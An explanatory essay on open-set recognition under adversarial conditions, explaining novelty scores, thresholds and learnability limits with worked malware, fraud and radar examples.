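# Recognizing new categories when an opponent controls the data

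## What changes when an opponent invents the new categories?

Open-set recognition is the part of machine learning that deals with inputs belonging to none of the categories a classifier has learned. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new inputs into classes, such as photographs into species, radar pulses into types of radar, or software into families of malware. The standard design relies on the closed-set assumption that every future input will belong to one of the classes in the training data. C. K. Chow published work in 1957 and 1970 on when a classifier should decline to answer. According to *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018), Walter Scheirer and colleagues first stated the open-set problem formally in 2013.

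In textbook cases, a new class appears by accident, such as an engine fault missing from the maintenance records or an insect missing from a survey's list. The problem changes when someone creates the new class deliberately and benefits if the classifier mislabels it. Malware authors, fraudsters and the designers of military radars all do this.

### Why a newcomer gets an old label

Suppose a classifier is trained on three malware families: ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files and demands payment, programs that steal banking passwords, and programs that fill the screen with advertisements. For each program, the classifier computes a score per family and converts the three scores into percentages that sum to 100. Then a fourth family appears, which secretly uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) explains that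 a closed-set classifier always returns the most likely known class. The classifier therefore labels the miner as ransomware or as one of the other two families.

The percentages don't show this. Suppose an ordinary ransomware program gets raw scores of 9.0, 6.4 and 5.6. The usual conversion, softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving 90, 7 and 3 percent. Now suppose the miner matches nothing well and gets 1.0, −1.6 and −2.4. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the percentages are too. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so it discards the overall level of the scores, which here was the only sign that the program was strange. In *CADE*, a system for spotting unfamiliar malware, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) likewise note that a high percentage means a sample fits class A better than class B, which is badly misleading if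 it belongs to neither.

Raw scores can also mislead, because many classifiers draw a boundary between classes and assign higher confidence to inputs farther from it. Mahdavi and Carvalho give the example of a classifier that separates bicycles from airplanes. It labels everything on the airplane side an airplane, however far it lies from the training examples, so it may mislabel a very strange object with very high confidence.

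A class is known if the training data hold labeled examples of it, and new if they hold none. Open-set recognition means labeling inputs from known classes correctly while marking inputs from new classes as unknown. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, counts doing both at once among the main challenges. Scheirer's formal version starts from the region far from all training examples, called open space, O. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier gives input x a known label and 0 where it declines. The open space risk is then

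R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where S is the whole space under consideration. In words, it is the share of the labeled territory that lies far from any evidence. Training minimizes this risk plus a weighted term for errors on the training data, because a classifier could otherwise reduce the risk by labeling almost nothing. The definition leaves open how to measure "far", and the methods for doing so differ a good deal.

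### One hundred inputs

A system usually computes a novelty score, which measures how poorly an input fits the known classes, and flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. It abstains on flagged inputs, meaning it declines to label them, usually so that a person or a slower process can decide. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as a predictor that proposes a label and a rejector that determines whether to release it.

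Suppose that 100 programs arrive, 90 from the three known families and 10 from the fourth.

| Where the program comes from | Correct known label | Wrong known label | Flagged, no label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three known families | 78 | 3 | 9 | 90 |
| Fourth family | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All | 78 | 7 | 15 | 100 |

A false alarm is an input from a known class that the system flags or abstains on. The system raises 9 false alarms on 90 inputs from known classes, a rate of 10 percent. A missed novelty is an input from a new class that gets a known label. The system misses 4 of the 10 inputs from the fourth family, or 40 percent, so its detection rate is 60 percent. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier labels itself, which is 85 percent here. Selective risk is the error rate among those 85 inputs. Seven of their labels are wrong, so the selective risk is 8.2 percent.

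Only 10 percent of ordinary programs trigger a false alarm, but 9 of the 15 programs sent to the analysts are ordinary. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, recommend controlling this second proportion, whose expected value is the false discovery rate, when each follow-up costs money. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the fourth family but also send more ordinary programs to the analysts. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, plot the trade-off as a curve of the error rate on accepted inputs against the share rejected, from which a user can choose an acceptable point.

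### Four problems with similar symptoms

The miner belongs to a new class, and somebody has to study the program before a label for that class exists.

A known class can also change. If the ransomware authors rewrite their program so that it behaves unlike earlier versions, the old label is still right, but the classifier needs retraining on new examples of that class. Yang and colleagues call this in-class evolution. Papers use similar terms for different changes. *FARM* (2026), a proposed framework for classifying Windows malware, uses "label drift" for the arrival of new families, while *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) uses "label shift" for a change in how common a class is. Security researchers tend to call all of these concept drift, meaning any change over time in the data or in the correct labels.

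An input can also be ambiguous between two known classes. A program that encrypts files and also steals passwords may belong where the first two families overlap, so it is familiar but fits two labels. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that more training data will not resolve a true overlap, though measuring additional features might. Geng and colleagues warn against confusing open-set recognition with the older kind of abstention, which assumes a closed set and rejects inputs because confidence is low. For classifiers with two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues separate ambiguity from novelty by keeping every label that past examples make plausible. If both labels remain, the input is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is novel.

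Finally, an attacker can slightly alter a known input, such as a ransomware sample, to fool the classifier. A person examining the altered sample would still recognize it as ransomware. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) studied this with images in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*. They found that small alterations also defeat open-set recognizers, and that defenses trained on known classes carried over poorly to inputs from new ones. The ability to handle new classes therefore doesn't guarantee safety against altered inputs from known classes, or the reverse.

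These distinctions are not sharp. Analysts must judge how much rewriting turns an old family into a new one, and Hendrickx and colleagues list deliberately misleading inputs among the causes of novelty. Still, the remedies differ enough that an operator who gets only the label "unknown" does not yet know what to do.

### When the new class has an author

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can track environmental change. Some specimens will belong to species absent from the training data. These species live in the stream regardless of the classifier, and they don't change to resemble the species it accepts. Scientists can estimate what share of a sample they make up, and the ones found next month will probably look much like this month's.

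We can't safely assume any of this about the cryptocurrency miner. Its developers earn money for as long as it goes unrecognized, and Barbero and colleagues attribute the constant change in malware to this profit motive. Even if many groups release new families at random, without trying to evade detectors, the ones that detectors miss will last longest and spread furthest, so the surviving families will tend to be those the current detector handles worst.

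An opponent can also watch how the classifier responds. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposes a model of the attacker that includes the feedback available from the classifier, such as the labels it gives to inputs the attacker submits. The opponent can also wait before using a new category. If a military keeps a radar mode off the air until a war begins, no amount of peacetime data will contain it.

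For a fixed detector and threshold, the fourth family can affect the detection rate but not the false alarm rate. In the table, the false alarm rate is 9 out of 90, and all 90 of those programs come from known families. A sample of clean data is therefore enough to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, as both Bates and colleagues and the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) show. The detection rate, 6 out of 10, describes ten particular programs that the opponent has already made.

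Suppose the opponent learns which four programs got through and makes the next ten resemble them. All ten now get known labels, so the detection rate falls from 60 percent to zero, while the false alarm rate stays at 10 percent. Coverage rises from 85 to 91 percent, and the analysts' queue shrinks from 15 programs to 9. Selective risk rises to 14.3 percent (13 errors among 91 labels), but the operators cannot see that without the true labels, so the higher coverage and shorter queue make the system seem to have improved.

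Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee on the detection rate for new-class inputs drawn from one fixed distribution, but they say this assumption is "not appropriate for adversarial settings". The same asymmetry appears in control engineering. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) analyzed a detector for falsified sensor readings in automated physical systems. Their limit on false alarms holds whatever policy the attacker follows, provided that the attacks are intermittent. Their limit on missed attacks holds only if the attacker uses a certain minimum energy, and an attacker who knows this can stay below it.

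The false alarm rate is reliable only if the known classes stay as they were. Chaudhari and Wald (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, observe that most open-set guarantees assume this, and offer a method that tolerates shifts in the known classes if the new class is separable from them. An opponent would try to remove that separability. In the running example, the three known families are also written by people who can change their programs and so raise the false alarm rate on them. The rate is most trustworthy for data that the opponent does not write, such as legitimate software, though ordinary users and developers also change their habits.

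### Malware, fraud and electronic warfare

In malware analysis, the opponent is whoever writes the malicious program, and each class is a family of programs that share code or behavior. New families are common. A security company gave Yang and colleagues a sample of 20,613 malicious Windows programs that had appeared between August 2019 and February 2020, and the sample contained 395 families. An analyst can establish what a quarantined program does by taking it apart, but this takes time and considerable expertise, and nobody can do it for every program that arrives. Some new families will also escape quarantine. Barbero and colleagues describe the case of a family that looks identical to harmless apps in every feature the classifier measures, so no novelty score computed from those features could flag it.

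Operators of fraud detection systems learn fewer true labels, and learn them less reliably for unflagged transactions. The opponent is anyone who profits from deceiving a bank, a shop or their customers. A system may have just two labels, legitimate and fraudulent, with many different schemes under the second, so a new scheme typically passes as a legitimate payment. Bates and colleagues describe how someone reviews a flagged transaction and may contact the customer. The customer can often confirm whether it was fraudulent. Nobody calls about an unflagged payment, so the bank learns that it missed a fraud only if the victim notices and complains. This is censored feedback, where the system's own decisions determine which true labels its operators learn. Fraud is also rare, and Liu and colleagues note that their method needs a very large sample to estimate a threshold when new-class inputs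 are a very small share of the total, as in fraud.

Operators in electronic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals, have the least information to work with. The opponent is another country's military, and a class is usually a type of radar. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, airborne systems must identify a threatening radar before they can select a preprogrammed countermeasure, and this works less well as programmable digital radars replace fixed analog ones. An opponent that once needed new hardware to create a new class may now need only new software. *Cognitive electronic warfare*, a trade-press article in Military Embedded Systems, quotes an expert who expects adaptive radars to be able to use a new waveform for every transmission. It would then be hard to say whether each waveform is a new class or a variation within an old one.

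A class can also be a single device. Radio fingerprinting identifies individual transmitters by tiny imperfections in their hardware, and *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the same failure in this setting, where a classifier can confidently mistake an unlisted transmitter for a listed one.

During a mission, analysts can't check a new category by taking the enemy's radar apart or calling a customer. DARPA's *BLADE*, a program on hostile radio communications, aimed to use changes observable over the air to judge whether a countermeasure had worked. Such feedback consists of signals that the opponent chooses to transmit.

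## How does a classifier decide that an input fits none of its classes?

Nobody can train a detector on examples of a class that doesn't exist yet, so a novelty score has to come from other sources, such as the classifier's own outputs, the distance between an input and the training data, a model of ordinary data, or stand-in examples of strange inputs. Every score depends on an assumption about where new classes will lie, and an opponent who knows the assumption can try to make it false.

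### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest method uses softmax probabilities, the percentages the classifier assigns to each known class. If the highest one falls below a threshold, say 70 percent, the system flags the input. This assumes that the classifier will split its probability among known classes when an input belongs to a new one.

A classifier often fails to detect that an input fits none of its classes. Suppose a cryptocurrency-mining program gets raw scores of 3.0 for ransomware, 0.0 for password theft and −0.5 for advertising. Raising e to these powers gives 20.1, 1.0 and 0.6, which sum to 21.7, so ransomware receives 20.1/21.7, or 93 percent. A genuine ransomware program with raw scores of 9.0, 6.4 and 5.6 receives only 90 percent, so any minimum percentage high enough to reject the miner also rejects the ransomware.

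One fix is to skip the conversion and use the highest raw score, which is 3.0 for the miner and 9.0 for the ransomware. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommend this "maximum logit score" (a logit is a raw score) because unfamiliar inputs tend to activate a network weakly, and the raw scores preserve that weakness. The closely related energy score is the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which is 3.1 for the miner and 9.1 for the ransomware. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared many scores on image benchmarks and found that these two tended to do best.

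Both scores rely on the assumption that a new class will only weakly resemble every known class. Dietterich and a coauthor (2022) proposed the "familiarity hypothesis", that such scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If that's right, a program can do something new and still be accepted as known ransomware if it has enough of the features the classifier associates with ransomware. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls the result the "familiarity trap", in which new classes very similar to known ones get known labels with high confidence. This happens by chance in nature, but an opponent can cause it deliberately.

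### Limiting how far a label can reach

A raw score can also stay high far from all the training data, as with the classifier that labeled everything on one side of its boundary an airplane. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues pointed out the same problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* for support vector machines, classifiers that in their basic form split the input space with a flat boundary. Open space risk is a measure of this problem.

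For example, a single measurement might run from 0 to 101, with all the ransomware examples between 2 and 4 and anything from 1 to 5 counted as near them. A classifier that labels everything above 1 as ransomware covers a stretch of length 100, of which 96 is open space, so its open space risk is 0.96. If we add a second boundary at 6, it covers a stretch of length 5, of which 1 is open, and the risk falls to 0.2. Scheirer and colleagues' "1-vs-set machine" does essentially this by adding a second plane parallel to the first and adjusting both. They argue that, far from all known examples, there is no good reason to prefer one label to another.

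The second boundary protects against new classes that appear at 50, but not against one that appears at 3, where an opponent would want to place it.

A method also needs a space in which to measure distance. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which uses the space of raw class scores because these scores form patterns. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the scores for great white sharks and whales as well as for hammerheads, but not the score for baseballs. An image that scores high for hammerhead without the rest of this pattern is suspect.

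1. After ordinary training, take the training examples of each class that the network labels correctly and average their raw scores. The result is the class mean.
2. Measure the distance from each of these examples to its class mean, and keep the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20 per class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to them. This curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from the largest on record. For an input at distance d from the class mean, the fitted curve gives F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), where τ, λ and κ are the fitted location, scale and shape. OpenMax treats F(d) as the probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
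4. For a new input, take the classes with the highest raw scores (ten worked best) and move part of each score to an extra class called "unknown". The part moved is F(d) times a weight that shrinks from the top-ranked class to the tenth.
5. Apply softmax to the revised scores, with "unknown" included. Reject the input if "unknown" comes out highest, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

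The miner has raw scores of 3.0, 0.0 and −0.5. For brevity, this example revises only the top class, ransomware, with full weight. If the miner lies far from the ransomware mean, so that F(d) is 0.9, then 2.7 of the 3.0 points move from ransomware to "unknown". Softmax over 2.7, 0.3, 0.0 and −0.5 gives "unknown" 83 percent and ransomware 8 percent. The genuine ransomware is close to its mean, with F(d) at 0.05, so only 0.45 of its 9.0 points move and the ransomware probability falls from 90 to 86 percent.

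Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used 50,000 ordinary test images, 15,000 images from categories absent from training, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are synthetic patterns that networks label confidently even though they look meaningless to people. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold. Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, as measured in the space of raw scores.

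The proof doesn't help with a new class that lands near the mean of a known class. Bendale and Boult say that OpenMax will probably not reject unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones, such as another kind of shark. They are somewhat reassured that a deceptive image must also reproduce the right scores for 999 other classes. A malware classifier with three families has much less of this protection, because an opponent has to match only three scores.

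### Distance in a learned representation

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its features, and computes the class scores from those. Many methods measure distance among the features, which hold more detail than the scores. The nearest-neighbor score is the distance to the k-th closest training example, for some chosen k. The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features z with each class mean μ_c and allows for how much the class varies in each direction, which the matrix Σ_c records:

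d²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Distance from a class can be scaled by how much its members typically vary. If ransomware programs typically vary by 5 units along one feature and by 1 unit along another, a gap of 10 units counts as 2 on the first and 10 on the second. CADE measures distance in a learned representation of malware. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) used a refined Mahalanobis distance as its main point of comparison across 38 image networks.

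All this assumes that features which separate the known classes from one another will also separate them from new ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, a task that doesn't require learning how dogs differ from cats. The network was 95 percent accurate, but when they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC, the usual measure of success here, is the chance that a randomly chosen new-class input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known-class one, so guessing gives 0.5.

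To test whether a better distance measure would help, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and new images, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets, so the information was largely missing from the features. Error from this missing information still exceeded 5 percent for a very large network trained on internet-scale data. In other cases, the features contained the information, but less relevant directions in feature space obscured it. Keeping only the most relevant directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of new images made detection worse on others.

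An opponent therefore doesn't need to imitate ransomware in every respect, as long as the new family differs from known ones only in ways that the classifier had no reason to measure.

### Density and reconstruction

Another approach models the ordinary data directly, without using the labels. A density model estimates how probable each input is, and the system flags improbable ones. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, can be used similarly. Because it is trained only on known classes, it should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the novelty score. The survey *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) describes a version by Oza and Patel that conditions the rebuilding on a class.

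Density-based detection relies on the assumption that inputs from new classes look rare. Even a perfect density model can misjudge which inputs are new, as a small example adapted from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose a measurement of known programs follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new family follows the same curve centered on 2. A program measuring −3 is very improbable under the known curve, so a density model flags it, but it is about 3,000 times more probable under the known curve than under the new one. A program from the new family measuring 0.5 looks ordinary to the same model. The best detector for this family would flag high values. A badly wrong density model, centered far to the left of all the data, would rank programs in that order, but choosing it would require already knowing where the new family lies.

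The effect also shows up in real data. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model of image features worse, it got better at detecting new images. So if an opponent assembles a new class from common parts, it may look probable and be reconstructed accurately, even if nobody has combined the parts that way before.

### Training on example outliers

If the trouble is that the network has never seen inputs from outside its classes, one could train it on some of these outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Their method trains the network as usual on the known classes, but also penalizes it for giving an outlier unequal probabilities across those classes. Mahdavi and Carvalho describe other versions, which put the outliers in a class of their own or train the network to respond to them weakly.

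Outlier exposure works very well on small image benchmarks, where Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of about 0.99 with it and 0.94 without it. On larger benchmarks it hurt performance. When they used photographs of scenes as the outliers, AUROC on unfamiliar bird species fell from 0.88 to 0.79, even for the species least like the known ones. They attribute the better results on the small benchmarks to a chance resemblance between the training outliers and the test outliers.

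Li and colleagues showed that outlier exposure depends on which outliers are used in training. They used a network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It recognized bottles and cans as new, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images of known classes. That would be a serious problem in malware classification, where known families keep changing.

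The method assumes that new classes will resemble the outliers that the defender could already collect. In security, those outliers are mostly old attacks, often public, and an opponent can look at the same collections and build an attack that differs from them.

### Do better classifiers make better novelty detectors?

Vaze and colleagues asked how much these techniques add. They trained three methods on standard image benchmarks, holding back some classes as new, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the new ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, and across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. They suggest that a more accurate classifier also tends to have better-calibrated probabilities, which makes low confidence more informative.

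Training an ordinary classifier for longer and on more varied data raised the AUROC of its plain softmax score from 0.58 to 0.83 on a benchmark with 20 known and 180 new classes. A leading specialized method also reached 0.83 with the same training changes. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have been progress in classification.

They also found that choosing new classes that resembled the known ones lowered AUROC on ImageNet by 5 to 6 percentage points, whereas raising the number of new classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6. This result matters more for adversarial settings, because an opponent gains more from one class that resembles the known ones than from many random classes.

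Later work has disputed the link with accuracy. Wang and colleagues, a team that includes two of the original authors, found the link on small datasets but the reverse on large ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports the most careful test so far, which applied 21 novelty scores to one network design trained on ImageNet in 56 different ways. AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76 percent, the accuracy of the standard training recipe (a rank correlation of 0.38), then declined slightly beyond that (−0.08). Some of the recipes that raise accuracy, such as blending training images together, also squeeze the features into a smaller region, where known and new inputs overlap more.

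The decline is small, and the test images included handwritten digits and textures, which poorly represent the open-set problem. Still, the pattern also held for new classes that resembled the known ones. Most of the networks at the low-accuracy end of the rise had been trained to resist small hostile alterations. A defender who trains a classifier this way may make it worse at detecting new classes.

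Results from other fields fit a modest version of the original claim, that a poor classifier probably makes a poor novelty detector. Once the classifier is decent, however, its accuracy is a weak guide to how it will treat a new class. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports accuracies of only 0.55 to 0.74 on known seizure types, and the softmax score reached an AUROC of just 0.55 on new ones. In *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), a study of an electronic nose for plant diseases, every classifier was at least 98.6 percent accurate, yet the methods differed on new classes. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the method that best recognized new network attacks was less accurate on known traffic than its rivals.

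No single score is best in every setting. SCALE, which adjusts a network's internal activity before computing the energy score, had the best average rank across the 56 networks that Krumpl and colleagues tested. But in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025), SCALE had an AUROC of 0.61 on African animals and 0.46, worse than guessing, on Swedish ones, while plain softmax had 0.93 and 0.91.

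### Do the scores measure novelty at all?

Li and colleagues think the field has a deeper problem that adjusting the scores won't fix. Softmax and similar scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, while distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a new class, and training only on known classes doesn't require a classifier to learn the difference.

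Experiments show that a classifier can be unsure about known objects and confident about new ones. Photographs that contain several known objects make a classifier unsure although nothing in them is new, and its scores barely separated such photographs from images of new classes (an AUROC of about 0.6). In a test of 14 networks, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of known images, softmax-type scores missed over 60 percent of the new images on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed more than 90 percent of the inputs from two other datasets.

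Krumpl and colleagues found something similar when they split the known images into those the classifier labeled correctly and those it mislabeled. The softmax score separated new images from correctly labeled ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from mislabeled ones with only 0.68, so it partly detects the classifier's own mistakes. A nearest-neighbor score dropped much less, from 0.89 to 0.84.

The scores often do well on benchmarks, so "the wrong question" is perhaps too harsh a judgment of their usefulness. Li and colleagues also accept that training on many more classes generally helps. But benchmark designers choose their new classes without trying to beat the detector. An opponent has every reason to look for a new class that the classifier labels with little uncertainty, because the detector would miss it.

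### Setting the threshold

Whichever novelty score is used, setting a threshold that limits false alarms requires only data from known classes. For example, an analyst can compute the novelty scores of 1,000 programs from known families that were not used in training, then sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent, the analyst uses the 951st score as the threshold. Only 49 of the 1,000 scores lie above it, and future programs from the same families will exceed it about as often.

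This doesn't show how much of a new family the system will detect. Suppose the threshold is 7. The system will catch all of the next family if its scores run from 8 to 12 and none of it if they run from 3 to 6, and the 1,000 known programs give no evidence about which will happen.

Nor can the operator work out which threshold is best. Let A(t) be the false alarm rate at threshold t, M(t) the share of new-class inputs missed, π the share of arriving inputs that belong to new classes, and c_A and c_M the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The expected cost per input is

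(1 − π) · c_A · A(t) + π · c_M · M(t)

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are new and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold until false alarms rise from 5 to 10 percent then reduces total harm only if it catches at least 25 more of every 100 new-class inputs. The operator can measure the false-alarm rate A(t) and estimate the harm from each kind of error, but the opponent controls the share of new-class inputs π and the miss rate M(t), and can change both after the operator chooses t.

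Developers often use examples from other categories as stand-ins for the unknown classes. Bendale and Boult tuned OpenMax on training images plus a sample of images from other categories, but they described this as basic calibration and said that optimizing over all unknown classes "cannot be done experimentally". *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on telling apart closely related classes, rejects a popular measure of open-set accuracy because it requires an estimated threshold, which need not match the real boundary between known and unknown classes. This objection is stronger when there is an opponent, because the class that would fix the boundary may not exist yet.

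The false alarm rate is the only thing the operator can set deliberately, and in practice it is limited by the review budget, the number of flagged cases that people can examine in a given period. If 1,000 ordinary programs arrive each day and analysts can examine 60, a 5 percent false alarm rate uses up 50 of those reviews and leaves 10 for anything new.

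## What can be guaranteed when the opponent chooses the inputs?

Learning theorists have studied which guarantees a defender can have beyond a limit on false alarms, and under what assumptions. Some theorems rule out any such guarantee, while others provide guarantees even against an opponent who can send any input at any time, provided that the classifier may abstain.

### Why no detector works for every new class

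In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a detector trained only on known classes can succeed. They call the task learnable if the error of a single training method approaches the lowest achievable error, as the training sample grows, for every combination of known and new classes under consideration. They proved that no such method exists when every possible combination is considered.

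Known and new programs can produce the same measurement. Suppose that 10 percent of known programs and 50 percent of programs from a new family produce a measurement of 5. If only 1 percent of arriving programs are new, the detector should accept a 5, because flagging it would be wrong for 9.9 percent of all inputs and accepting it for only 0.5 percent. If half of arriving programs are new, the detector should flag it, because accepting it would be wrong for 25 percent of all inputs and flagging it for only 5 percent. The training data are the same in both cases because they contain no new programs, so no method that relies only on them can choose correctly in both.

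AUROC doesn't depend on how common new inputs are, but no method can guarantee a near-optimal AUROC either. A detector has to rank some inputs as stranger than others, and the new class may consist of the ones it ranks as familiar. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm", where OOD (out-of-distribution) means unlike the training data.

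The problem remains even when known and new classes never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited flexibility, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved it for detectors of any kind. Suppose that known programs give measurements spread evenly between 0 and 1. A thousand training examples leave gaps between them. Known programs may fill those gaps too, or one narrow gap may really be empty except for a new family at a single value inside it. The training data can be the same either way. To be safe against every such family, a detector would have to reject nearly every value it has not already seen, so it would also reject nearly all known programs.

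If 10 percent of inputs are new, a system that labels everything as known is wrong 10 percent of the time. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that no method can keep its average error below 9 percent in every case without overlap. This disproved Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a suitable detector exists within a sufficiently simple set.

Garov and Chaudhuri also found assumptions that make detection possible. If every new class is at least a certain distance from the known ones, and the defender knows that distance, the detector can accept any input closer than that to a training example and flag the rest. It then never misses a new class, and its false alarms become rarer as the training sample grows. But the sample may have to be enormous, because their proof divides the region around the known inputs into small cubes, and the number of cubes can grow exponentially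 with the number of measurements. With ten measurements, and known data ten times as wide as the required distance, the upper limit in the proof is 10¹⁸ cubes.

Detection also becomes possible if the density of the known classes, or of the new one, changes smoothly, because the new class then can't occupy an arbitrarily narrow gap. Knowing that the known inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, is not enough when most of them lie on its edge. Many image collections probably meet conditions that allow detection, which may be why detectors do better on benchmarks than the impossibility theorems suggest. However, an opponent benefits from choosing inputs that violate these conditions.

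### Labeling a batch that an opponent has filled

All these theorems assume that the detector is finished before it sees any of the inputs it must judge. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Beyond Perturbations* and obtained a guarantee against an opponent who knows everything about the system.

In their setup, a learner first trains an ordinary two-label classifier on n labeled examples from some source. The same source then produces n test inputs. The opponent knows the classifier, the training data and the learner's code, and may replace any number of the test inputs with anything. The learner receives the altered batch, without labels, and chooses which inputs to label and which to abstain on. Two rates measure its success: the share of the altered batch that it labels wrongly, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of the original batch on which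 it would have abstained.

Suppose, for example, that a file is malicious exactly when one measurement falls inside some unknown interval. The malicious training files measure 4, 5 and 6, and the harmless ones measure 1 and 9. The interval must therefore begin somewhere between 1 and 4 and end somewhere between 6 and 9. A classifier that abstains in those two gaps makes no errors, whatever the opponent sends. With more training data, the gaps shrink and few ordinary files fall into them. If the classifier had to answer everywhere, the opponent could fill the whole batch with files from a gap where it guessed wrong.

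Abstention was enough in that example. Now suppose that all 1,000 training files are harmless. The malicious interval must fit between two neighboring training values, but we can't tell which two from the training data. If a classifier fixed in advance abstains in every gap, it will abstain on almost every future file, including the ordinary ones. If it labels some gaps harmless, the opponent may fill the batch with malicious files from one of them.

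A learner that sees the whole batch can solve this by abstaining only in gaps that hold more than 20 test files and labeling everything else harmless. The malicious interval lies within a single gap, so at most 20 labels are wrong. If the opponent sends more than 20 malicious files, they all fall in that gap and the learner abstains on them. On an ordinary batch of 1,000 files, the chance that the learner abstains at all is less than 1 in 2,000, because training and test files come from the same source and mix evenly.

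The general version needs a measure of how flexible the possible rules are. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2, because an interval can contain both of any two values, just one or neither, but no interval can contain the outer two of three values and leave out the middle one. With a higher d, the rules can fit more patterns, so the learner needs more data to tell them apart.

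Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works for any set of rules with a finite d:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled examples in the usual way.
2. Search for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, counting only inputs that the system still plans to label.
3. If such a rule exists, abstain wherever the two disagree and go back to step 2. If none exists, stop and let h label whatever remains.

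The true rule agrees with h on all the training data, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would qualify in step 2 and the search would continue. When the algorithm stops, h is therefore wrong on at most a share ε of the batch. False alarms are rare because Rejectron never abstains on a training example, and ordinary test inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

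With probability at least 1 − δ, both rates are at most

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, at 99 percent confidence, 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs limit each rate to 7.6 percent, and a million of each limit it to 0.9 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general. Reducing both rates to ε takes on the order of d/ε² examples in both the training set and the test batch.

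The guarantee doesn't limit how much of the altered batch the system will decline to label. If the opponent replaces 30 percent of the inputs and the false alarm limit is 1 percent, the system may abstain on up to 31 percent. Nobody could guarantee a lower rate, since abstaining may be the right response to every replaced input. This gives the opponent a way to flood the reviewers.

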